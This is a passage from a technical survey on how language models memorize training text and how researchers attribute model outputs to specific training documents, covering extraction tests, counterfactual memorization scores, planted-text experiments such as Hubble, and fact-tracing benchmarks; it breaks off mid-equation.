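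A correlation also can't show where to set the threshold, and the figure of 55% to 90% depends on that choice. The researchers set it at the average ratio for a few stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". For four-token names, the number of passages that passed changed little until they cut the threshold by more than half. For 50-token suffixes, between 4 and 29 passages passed at every threshold they tried. The counts are fairly stable, but nobody retrained the large models to check whether they would still reproduce the passages that failed if those passages were removed from the training data. The researchers call their retraining experiment a "proof of concept" and the score a "ranking proxy".

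The ratio can also mislead in the opposite direction. The continuation of the ten times table is almost certain after its opening and extremely unlikely after a random piece of text, so its ratio should be very high. Yet Liu and colleagues' retrained model completed the table without having trained on the original passage. The ratio measures whether a suffix depends on its prefix, not whether the model's knowledge of the suffix depends on one training text.

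The 55% to 90% figure is therefore best read as the share of passages that fail this particular test. It is a good reason to distrust extraction results for short, common names, but it has little bearing on a model that recites most of a novel. The retraining experiments are much stronger evidence that models can reproduce passages without training on exact copies.

### Texts that a model learns but never reproduces

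Training on a text can also greatly improve a model's predictions of it even if the model never writes it out. Morris and colleagues report a case in which they could identify training texts with a score of 0.97 out of 1, although the model reproduced none of them. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation in their own models between how easily they could identify a training text and how easily they could extract it.

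A text can have a high counterfactual score even if the model can't reproduce it, because reproducing a passage requires getting every token right in a row, while partial learning is enough to produce a gap. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of each token from 30% to 80%. The IN and OUT models then differ by 50 percentage points per token, a very large gap. But the IN model would reproduce a particular 50-token passage in only about one attempt in 70,000, since 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014. Zhang and colleagues' news models, for example, correctly predicted only about 48% of the tokens in their own training articles, so most of those articles would fail an extraction test even if they had high counterfactual scores.

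Developers can also prevent reproduction deliberately. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers used *goldfish loss*, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn an unbroken sequence. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free ebooks, into the training data up to 128 times each. Neither model reproduced the passages, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. This shows that a text can be in the training data many times without an extraction test detecting it, though it doesn't show how much the models had learned about the passages.

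Whether a text falls into this category depends on how researchers score it. If a text scores 1 when the model reproduces it exactly and 0 otherwise, the gap between IN and OUT models can't be larger than the rate at which the IN models reproduce it. A text they never reproduce therefore has no positive gap unless researchers use a finer score, such as per-token accuracy or loss. For these texts, the two views differ on how much a model has to learn before it counts as memorization. They differ more deeply on the passages that a model reproduces perfectly even after they were removed from its training data, because the question there is why the model reproduces them.

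### When the output matters more than its cause

Defenders of the verbatim view can also say that the cause often doesn't matter. If a chatbot prints someone's home address, that person is no better off if the model learned it from two pages instead of one, and a counterfactual score near zero for each page would not justify ignoring the leak.

For copyright, too, the model's output may matter more than which version of a text it trained on. Lemley and Cooper point out that a model can memorize many versions of a passage at once that differ only in punctuation or minor wording. On this account, it makes little difference which of those versions the model learned a protected passage from.

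Liu and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Researchers who try to make models forget data usually treat a model retrained without that data as the ideal result. Yet retrained models still wrote out some of the deleted passages, so a developer who wants to stop a model from producing a text can't rely on deleting that exact text from the training data. The developer also has to test the model's output and may have to block the text separately.

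The reply is less convincing when someone has to assign blame or choose a remedy. Copyright law generally forbids copying, and people who independently arrive at the same words haven't copied. A publisher therefore has to show that the model couldn't have produced the passage without some version of the publisher's text. Extraction alone can't show that, or whether deleting a particular document would stop the output.

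### Where the two measures agree

Suppose IN models reproduce a text at rate q(IN) and OUT models at rate q(OUT). Extraction tests measure q(IN), while the with-and-without comparison measures q(IN) − q(OUT). The two measurements are nearly equal when q(OUT) is close to zero, as it is for long, unpredictable texts without near-duplicates. They can differ greatly when an OUT model could learn the text from other pages or work it out.

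| Text | Does the model reproduce it? | Gap between IN and OUT models |
|---|---|---|
| A unique phone number that the model has learned | Yes | Large |
| A typical web page that a large model trained on once | No | Usually small |
| The Sixth Amendment, quoted in slightly different forms on many pages | Yes | Small |
| The ten times table | Yes | Close to zero |
| A unique article that the model has only partly learned | No | Large if scored token by token |

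The measures agree on the phone number and the typical web page. They disagree most about texts with many copies, like the Sixth Amendment. Since these are also the easiest texts to extract, a sample of text extracted from a model will contain many passages that don't depend on any single document. To find passages that do, researchers have to look for text that is both rare and hard to guess.

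## Why a rare text has a measurable effect, and what the measurement depends on

A web page with a phone number that appears nowhere else comes close to an ideal case for naming a training cause. It meets four conditions:

- It has clear boundaries, so people can agree on what to remove.
- Researchers can remove it exactly, leaving the rest of the training run as it was.
- Nothing else in the data could teach the model the same digits.
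- Removing it changes the model's predictions by more than training noise does.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Even the phone number's score depends on how much of the surrounding text researchers include. Suppose the page has 500 tokens, the number takes up ten of them, and training on the page raises the model's accuracy on those ten from 10% to 100%. If its accuracy on the rest of the page stays the same, its per-token accuracy on the whole page rises by only 10 × 0.9 / 500 = 0.018, about a ninth of the average score for RealNews articles, although the model has learned the number perfectly. To see the effect, researchers have to score the digits separately. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies to training data and found a similar problem, in that a model could memorize one detail about a person and miss another from the same text.

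Other texts have no clear boundaries. A running news story has no obvious first or last document, so two researchers trying to remove it could delete different documents and measure different effects.

Exact removal is difficult in fine-tuning experiments because the starting model has already been trained, possibly on the same text. Deleting the text from the fine-tuning data doesn't undo that earlier learning, so the OUT models may still predict the text well, which would make its score too low. Deletion can also change too much. If it shifts every later text into a different batch, it acts like a new seed and adds noise.

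If the data contains a substitute for the text, the OUT models learn from the substitute and the gap shrinks. What counts as a substitute depends on the test. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on reworded versions of the biographies could still supply personal details in response to new prompts, so a reworded copy can replace the original if the test is about facts. Related text seems to help much less if the test is about exact wording. Wei and colleagues found that a book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how easily a model with 1 billion parameters memorized its passages, and only a slight one for a model with 8 billion. They had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because web pages are more likely to discuss those books.

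### Planting texts at random

Wei and colleagues designed Hubble, a set of openly available models, so that they could measure the effects of added texts in fairly large training runs. They trained models of both sizes on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each combination they trained a standard model and a *perturbed* one, whose data also contained book passages, biographies, court cases, chats and benchmark questions. They prepared the data for the perturbed models as follows:

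1. They searched the web text for documents that matched the texts they planned to add, and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.
2. They assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller collections.
3. They placed each copy between two existing documents, with a marker at either end, and never split a copy across two training sequences.

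The added copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one, and the perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests.

The texts with zero copies are the controls, like the numbers that nobody drew in the canary experiment. Chance decided which texts the model trained on, so if the model predicts those texts better on average than the zero-copy texts, the difference must come from training on them or from luck. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of luck.

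Subset sampling averages over models. Zhang and colleagues used 400 models to score one article, while Wei and colleagues used many texts to measure memorization in one model. Neither design isolates the effect of one text on one model.

In Hubble, a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to make models trained on 100 billion tokens more accurate on three sets of benchmark questions. With Wikipedia passages, the result depended on the test. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on passages with four copies, but a test of verbatim reproduction showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

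The result also depended on the prompt. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the same model could fill in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the other details, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the person's name.

The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger dataset on nearly every test. Timing also made a large difference. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and added the texts during only part of each run. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model trained on copies spread throughout the run. This fits the Pythia results, in which the final batches had the strongest lasting effects.

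All these texts were in the same training run, so one could have changed the effect of another. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three models, each with only one category of these texts (copyright, privacy or benchmarks). Each behaved like the full model on the texts in its category. This rules out large interactions between the categories, but not between individual texts.

The effect of a single copy in a commercial model is hard to predict. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble dataset, which should weaken the effect of each copy. But larger models memorize texts from fewer copies, which should strengthen it.

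### How much the noise can hide

An effect can be real even if it is smaller than training noise, but measuring it can take an enormous number of runs. The best measurements of this noise come from work on the *linear datamodeling score*, the standard test for training data attribution methods.

Researchers add up an attribution method's scores for the texts in a subset to predict an output of models trained on that subset, such as their loss on a test document. They then train models on many random subsets, usually several times each with different seeds, and average the outputs for each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and these averages. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

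Noise lowers the score even for a perfect method. Let λ be the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, and let R be the number of runs per subset. Vary and colleagues use the relation

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

(The formula applies to the ordinary correlation, which they then convert to a rank correlation.) Putting their median values of λ into it gives the highest correlation that a perfect method could be expected to get:

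| Training task | λ | With one run per subset | With five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The image classifier started from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. This probably explains part of the difference in noise.

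Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They train at least two models on each subset and measure how much the outputs differ between runs on the same data. Noise widens the spread of outputs across subsets, but it doesn't systematically raise or lower the outputs that go with high predictions, so they can subtract its contribution from the spread and recalculate the correlation. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left much less bias than averaging over twenty runs.

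Those ratios are for random halves of the data, and the comparison is much worse for a single example. A rough calculation assumes that the effects of *n* examples add up and that each example has an even chance of being in the subset. If a typical example changes the output by τ, the choice of subset produces a standard deviation of about τ√n / 2. The GPT-2 experiment used 4,656 chunks of text, so τ would be about 3% of that standard deviation. The noise is √0.39, or about 62%, of the same standard deviation, so it is roughly 21 times as large as the effect of one chunk.

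At that size, reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 3,600 runs with the chunk and as many without it. For one of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, it would take about 340,000 of each.

Direct tests also suggest that the effect of a single example is hard to distinguish from noise. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits. They removed each image in turn, retrained with ten seeds, and measured the effect on 900 test images. They then calculated a *p-value* for each effect, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the removal had made no difference. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05, but the average was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 photographs.

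When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the starting parameters and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. So the starting parameters were the larger source of noise, at least for the digits. A few pairs of training and test images showed clear effects despite the noise.

Both the rough calculation and these tests concern how one example affects the prediction of another. The phone number is an easier case because researchers can test the model on the digits themselves. If an IN model gives them a probability of 50% and an OUT model gives them 10⁻¹⁰, the log-probabilities differ by about 22, which is too large a difference for any plausible variation between seeds to explain.

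### Learning that would have happened anyway

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a gap between IN and OUT models can be well above the noise and still not be due entirely to memorization. During training, an OUT model gets better at predicting a text it has never seen, because it is learning the language, and an IN model may only be making the same improvement sooner.

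Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare the IN model with the OUT model at its best. They count a text as *contextually memorized* once the IN model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that the OUT model reaches on any pass through the data:

contextual score = (lowest OUT loss − current IN loss) / lowest OUT loss.

They also calculate a counterfactual score after each pass, using loss where Zhang and colleagues used accuracy:

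counterfactual score = (current OUT loss − current IN loss) / current OUT loss.

Each score is set to 0 if its formula gives a negative number. Both formulas can be rewritten as 1 minus the ratio of the IN loss to an OUT loss. The counterfactual score uses the current OUT loss, and the contextual score uses the lowest. Since the lowest OUT loss can't be higher than the current one, the contextual score can't be higher than the counterfactual score or become positive before it does. Ghosh and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

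An example with invented numbers shows how the scores come apart:

| Passes through the data | IN loss | OUT loss | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

After five passes, the IN model predicts the text better than the OUT model does, but the OUT model will later exceed the IN model's five-pass performance without training on the text. After 40 passes, part of the gap exists because the OUT model has become worse at predicting new text as it memorized other texts. The same must have happened to Zhang and colleagues' overfitted models, so comparing their IN models with OUT models from about the fifth pass would have given lower scores.

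To show how much the choice of measure matters, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on strings of digits from an artificial grammar. They tracked a frequent string, a less frequent one and a rare one. For comparison, they trained other models without any copies of the string in question. By the criterion that a string is memorized once its loss drops below 0.2, the model memorized the frequent string first, after 6 passes, then the less frequent one after 10 and the rare one after 12. By both the counterfactual and the contextual measure, the order was reversed.

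The order reversed because frequent strings share patterns with many other strings. An OUT model learns those patterns from the other strings and predicts the frequent string well, so the IN model takes longer to predict it better than the OUT model does. The reversal did not occur in every artificial language tested, but the measures also gave conflicting results for natural text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

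The counterfactual score can be defended even if all this is true. It compares two models after the same amount of training, so the text is the only systematic difference between them. The contextual score may compare an IN model after 40 passes with an OUT model after 12, which mixes the effect of the text with the effect of further training. A text can also be a cause even if it only speeds up an effect. Someone who copies the model after five passes could tell from the IN model's lead that the text was in its training data, even though an OUT model would eventually have caught up.

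Ghosh and colleagues do not rank the two measures, because people use them for different purposes. The counterfactual score is suited to finding the earliest sign of a privacy risk, and the contextual score to identifying what a model could have learned only from the text itself. The choice matters less for models that go through their data once. If an OUT model's loss on a text keeps falling until training ends, its lowest loss is its final loss, and the two scores for the finished model are the same.

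### Whether such a variable score still measures a cause

Even a unique text's score can change with the model's size, the amount of other data, the number of passes and the test. It also changes over time. In the Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied, the average effect of training on a batch faded at first and leveled off after about 25,000 steps. Someone could conclude that the page with the phone number has no single effect.

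But much of this variation reflects real differences in what the model learned. A model that trains on the page near the end of its run may learn the number, while one that trains on it at the start may forget it. If developers limit each example's influence and add noise to the updates, as Carlini and colleagues did with canaries, the model may never learn the number. The page's effect depends on these conditions, just as a drug's effect depends on the dose and the patient. The variation can even be predictable. Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorization over training in a 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model well.

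The rest of the measured effect depends on whether researchers score the whole page or only the digits, whether they use loss or verbatim reproduction, and what fraction of the data they sample. Each combination gives a definite answer, but none is correct for every purpose. A claim such as "the model memorized this string more than that one" can therefore be true by one measure and false by another, as with the three strings of digits.

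The claim that the page taught a model the phone number is much less sensitive to these choices. Any test of the digits will show a large gap if the model has learned them. The sampled fraction matters little because there are no other copies to sample. The contextual score also agrees with the counterfactual one, since further training would not teach an OUT model ten random digits.

### From the average run to one model

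Even someone who cares about one particular chatbot can sometimes rely on an average over runs, which Lesci and colleagues call *architectural* memorization, such as when OUT models never succeed. Suppose that 60% of IN models complete the number and no OUT model does. The score is 0.6, but an IN model that completes the number would almost certainly have failed without the page, as all the OUT models did. The 0.6 is therefore not the page's share of responsibility for that model's success.

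Suppose that 60% of IN models and 30% of OUT models complete some other text. Out of 100 seeds, 60 succeed with the text and 30 succeed without it. At most 30 seeds can succeed both ways, so at least half of the 60 successes depend on the text. All 60 might depend on it, if the 30 seeds that succeed without it are all among the 40 that fail with it. From the averages alone, the chance that a given model's success depended on the text could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

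Narrowing that range requires holding the run fixed. One way is MAGIC, the method in which Ilyas and Engstrom multiply each text's loss by a weight. After training a model, they work backward through the run from the last step to the first, calculating how a slight change in each weight would have changed the final output. If *f* is the output and *wᵢ* is the weight of text *i*, the predicted effect of removing a set of texts is

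change in *f* ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the texts in the set. One backward calculation gives predictions for every possible set, but only for one output, such as the loss on one test document. It takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC and aims to recover the derivatives for many outputs at once.

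The formula assumes that the output changes linearly as the weights go from 1 to 0. This works well when the removal has a small effect. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data, but worse when they removed 20%.

A unique text's effect on the model's prediction of that text can be too large for a linear approximation to be accurate. In the invented example where one copy raises a token's probability from 1% to 35%, removing the copy would raise the loss by 3.54, but the derivative predicts an increase of only 3.96 × 0.654 ≈ 2.59. The prediction has the right sign but is more than a quarter too small.

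In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic. They used MAGIC to predict how removing 512-token blocks of training data would change the loss on new arithmetic problems, then tested the predictions by removing random sets of blocks and retraining. Across four stretches of 100 training steps, the median correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86 in one and at least 0.99 in the other three.

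The method failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The derivatives grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward, which compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Lee and colleagues then capped the derivatives to keep them finite. The resulting scores correlated with actual retraining at only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, too low to distinguish from chance with the twelve sets they removed in each.

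Despite this failure, the blocks could still have had a definite effect on the finished model, and someone could measure it by removing a block and repeating the run with the same seed. But the result might be of little use for any other run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks again with a different seed, batch size or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the two rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. A block among the most influential in one run was hardly more likely than any other to be among them in the next.

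Those scores measured how practice on some problems affected others, and many of the blocks could have taught the model the same arithmetic. But if ten random digits appear on only one page, the model can learn them only from that page, although a new seed may change whether it does.

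## Do widely repeated facts have identifiable source documents?

Researchers can search training data for a phone number because it is always the same string of digits. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is harder to search for because it has no fixed wording, and many pages only imply it or give part of it.

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that knows Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The model could have learned this from a sentence that states it, or inferred it from one that says he was born in Honolulu. Deleting every sentence that mentions Hawaii would not prevent that inference.

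A document can also mention the right names without stating the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's main subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They checked 300 of these documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the other 40% contained nothing useful.

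A search for the source of a fact can fail for two reasons. The fact may be overdetermined, so that no single document has much effect and even a better search wouldn't find one that does. Or the documents may have a large joint effect, but the attribution method can't pick them out from the rest of the data. Much of the evidence about facts comes from tests of attribution methods, so it is easy to mistake a weak method for a fact without a source.

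### Fact tracing

Akyürek and colleagues introduced the term *fact tracing* for identifying the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. To test methods for doing this, they needed facts whose source they knew. They took mT5, a multilingual model from Google, fine-tuned it on sentences from Wikipedia, and kept the facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. They treated the sentences that state such a fact, which they called its *proponents*, as the correct sources. In this dataset, FTRACE-TREX, each question has 83 proponents on average. (This counts a sentence more than once if it appears with different words blanked out.)

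The researchers tried two kinds of attribution method. One scores a document by how similar the model's internal representations of the document and the question are. The other uses gradients to compare how training on the document would change the model's parameters with how they would have to change to make the model's answer more probable. The more closely the directions of these two changes agree, the higher the document's score. For comparison, the researchers also used BM25, a decades-old search formula that doesn't involve the model. It counts the words a document shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

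Each method's score was its *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the first proponent in the method's ranking. BM25 scored 0.78 and the best attribution method scored 0.68, even though the attribution methods only had to sort a few hundred candidates that always included the proponents.

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test was unfair to attribution methods. The proponents often shared wording with the questions, which helps BM25, and mT5 may already have partly learned many of the facts. They therefore made a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, of invented facts about invented entities that each had several names. On it, a gradient-based method scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. *DATE-LM* (2025) likewise criticized fact-tracing benchmarks in general because shared wording lets simple word matching do well.

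### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

Both datasets assume that a model learned a fact from the sentences that state it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tested this assumption on FTRACE-TREX by deleting examples and fine-tuning again. Deleting all the proponents of 50 facts lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by only 12%. Deleting the examples BM25 ranked highest lowered it by 10%, and deleting those ranked highest by TRAK, their gradient-based method, lowered it by 34%, although TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding proponents.

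In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and deleted the same number of examples for every method. Their 50 facts had 11,522 proponents among about 1.56 million training examples. They also tried improved versions of TRAK and of EK-FAC, an influence-function method.

| Which 11,522 examples they deleted | Share of the proponents deleted | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
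|---|---|---|
| All the proponents | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's top choices | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's top choices | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's top choices, improved version | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's top choices, improved version | 28% | 46 |

So the examples that most influenced the model were largely not the ones that stated the facts. Park and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A model might combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt" to answer a question that neither sentence answers alone. It might also learn a pattern from a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians, and use it to infer that people from Korea are Korean. Yu and colleagues found evidence of such patterns. Deleting the examples selected by EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same type, but by no more than 4 points on facts of other types.

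Pretraining could also explain these results. Before fine-tuning, mT5 had trained on a web collection that included Wikipedia, so it may have nearly learned many of the facts, and fine-tuning may mostly have taught it how to answer questions in this format. Deleting a fact from the fine-tuning data would then have little effect. The experiments are good evidence that stating a fact is different from influencing a model's answer, but they are poor evidence about where the model first learned the fact.

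### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Their *Controlled Attribution Benchmark*, or CATT, has two tasks.

In the first, the researchers added made-up function names and answers to the model's vocabulary and taught it 50 facts, such as that the function f7 always returns v7. Another language model wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in seven styles including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The test questions, which had the form "The output of f7(67) is", used a phrase and a range of numbers that did not appear in these documents.

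The second task is to learn rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, locked or heavy. A test question might then involve a "valise" with a combination of properties that did not appear in training.

For a fact with *N* documents, the benchmark measures *Recall@N*, the fraction of those documents that a method ranks in its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02 however many documents there are, because there are 50 facts.

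In some versions of the first task, the researchers also added a one-line *distractor* for every document, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7". It has the same form as the test question and the same answer, but it is about a different function. These were the results for the first task:

| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK, with distractors | EK-FAC | EK-FAC, with distractors | BM25, with distractors |
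|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Without distractors, BM25 scored perfectly throughout, while no other gradient-based method in the main comparison scored above 0.35. On the sorting rules, BM25 was again perfect, and none of those methods scored above 0.32.

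These low scores are failures of the methods. The new function names had no meaning before fine-tuning, so the model must have learned the facts from the documents. With five or more documents per fact and no distractors, the model answered every test question correctly. Some of TRAK's decline comes from compressing each document's gradient to 4,000 numbers to save computation. When Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000 numbers instead, TRAK's recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

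As the number of documents increased, the model also trained on each one fewer times. The researchers kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model trained on a lone document 200 times but on each of 50 documents only four times. The decline in recall could be due to the larger number of documents or to the fewer repetitions of each. In ordinary pretraining, though, the two usually go together, since a common fact appears on many pages and the model trains on most of them only once or a few times.

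### What the benchmark can and cannot identify

CATT's ground truth applies to groups of documents. Its design guarantees that 50 documents together taught the model a fact, but the researchers did not test whether deleting any single one made a difference.

Their accuracy figures suggest that such a test would find no effect. Each smaller dataset is part of the larger ones, so deleting 45 of the 50 documents about each fact leaves the dataset with five. Models trained on either one answered every question correctly. The 45 extra documents therefore made no difference to accuracy, at least when the model could make more passes through the remaining five. Deleting just one of the 50 would almost certainly have made no difference either.

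An attribution method that perfectly predicted the result of every leave-one-out comparison would give all 50 documents a score near zero, and could do badly on the benchmark. Perfect recall means a method has found all the documents in the group, which is useful to someone who wants to delete them all, but it doesn't show that the model needed any particular one.

### Two fixes, and the strength of word matching

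Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of how gradient-based methods score a document.

One problem is the factor 1 − *p*, which shrinks the gradients of tokens that the model already predicts well, including the answer in a fact's own documents. The researchers replaced the usual loss, −ln *p*, with the *negative log-odds*, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], when computing the gradients of training documents. This removes the factor, so a token with a probability of 99% counts 100 times as much as before, and one with a probability of 50% counts twice as much. In one example from the sorting task, the change moved a correct document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

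A document's score is also an average over all its tokens. A typical document in the first task has about 240 tokens, only a few of which matter to the answer, while a distractor has about 12, most of which match the question. The researchers instead averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

The two fixes work best together. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the simplest gradient-based method had a recall of 0.01. Restricting it to the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks, the two fixes raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The best gradient-based method still averaged a recall of only 0.55 on the sorting rules. On FTRACE-TREX, nearly all of the improvement came from changing the loss.

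Even after these fixes, BM25 was the best method on the sorting rules. It does well because a document about f7 contains the rare word "f7", and a document about suitcases contains the same property words as the question. But BM25 would rank the documents in the same order for a model that had never trained on them. It finds the right documents on this benchmark because the researchers ensured that the documents about a fact were the ones the model learned it from. On FTRACE-TREX, where that doesn't hold, deleting the documents BM25 selected had a much smaller effect than deleting those the improved methods selected. *DataDignity* (2026) tries to make word matching less useful by using 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles, reworded versions of them, and distractors on the same topics.

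### Tracing facts through pretraining

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a model's entire pretraining data for the sources of facts. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, which by their count has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then used TrackStar, a gradient-based method, to rank every passage for each of 5,415 facts.

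A *tail-patch* test measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on a single passage. This avoids retraining the model for each test. The results were averaged over each method's top ten passages.

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 compared with 0.34. But one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, a step on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for the sentences labeled in the dataset as stating the fact.

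Many of the passages TrackStar ranked first look like the basis for an educated guess. The top passage for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The top passage for the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was a biography of a professor with the same first name, and the one for a Dutch writer's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some others were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

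The tail-patch test has an important weakness as evidence about causes, because it measures what one more exposure would do to a finished model, and a model that already knows a fact well has little left to learn from seeing it again. The test also closely resembles TrackStar, which ranks passages by their gradients in the finished model. But the deletion experiments on FTRACE-TREX don't share this weakness, and they showed the same mismatch between the passages that state a fact and the passages that influence the answer.

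The mismatch may be smaller in more capable models. As Chang and colleagues increased the model's size and the amount of training, more of TrackStar's top choices stated the fact. For facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top choices for the largest model stated the fact, and about another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. The share that stated the fact was lower for facts that appeared in more than 10,000 passages. One likely reason is that the model had learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training.

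### How knowledge grows with the number of documents

In medicine, a *dose-response curve* shows how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. Researchers can draw the same kind of curve for a fact, with the number of documents as the dose.

Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. If accuracy rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, that is about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The gain from one extra document is then roughly

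10 × log₁₀(11/10) ≈ 0.4 points if there are already ten, and

10 × log₁₀(10,001/10,000) ≈ 0.0004 points if there are already 10,000.

An effect of 0.0004 points would be too small to distinguish from training noise, even though the documents together could account for most of what the model learned about the subject. On such a curve, we should expect each document to have a negligible effect even when the group has a large one.

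This comparison is only a correlation, and questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons. To test whether the documents themselves mattered, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

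This experiment removed a group of documents from the pretraining data, so the model had no earlier stage of training in which to learn the facts. That may be why the deletions had a large effect here and a small one on FTRACE-TREX. The rule for choosing documents was also broader, since it included any document that mentioned both names. However, the experiment was crude because it deleted about 30% of C4, much of it irrelevant to the questions, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. It also tested only two cases, keeping all of the chosen documents or none of them, so it can't confirm the shape of the curve in between.

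Planting invented facts gives more control over how often a model sees each one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made up 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and wrote many paraphrases of each. They trained models from scratch on two languages at once. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the set of facts covered every combination of these counts. In models trained on one language, accuracy was at chance for facts that never appeared in training and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

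To find out how much an exposure in one language helps in another, they fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β(A) × exposures in A + β(B) × exposures in B,

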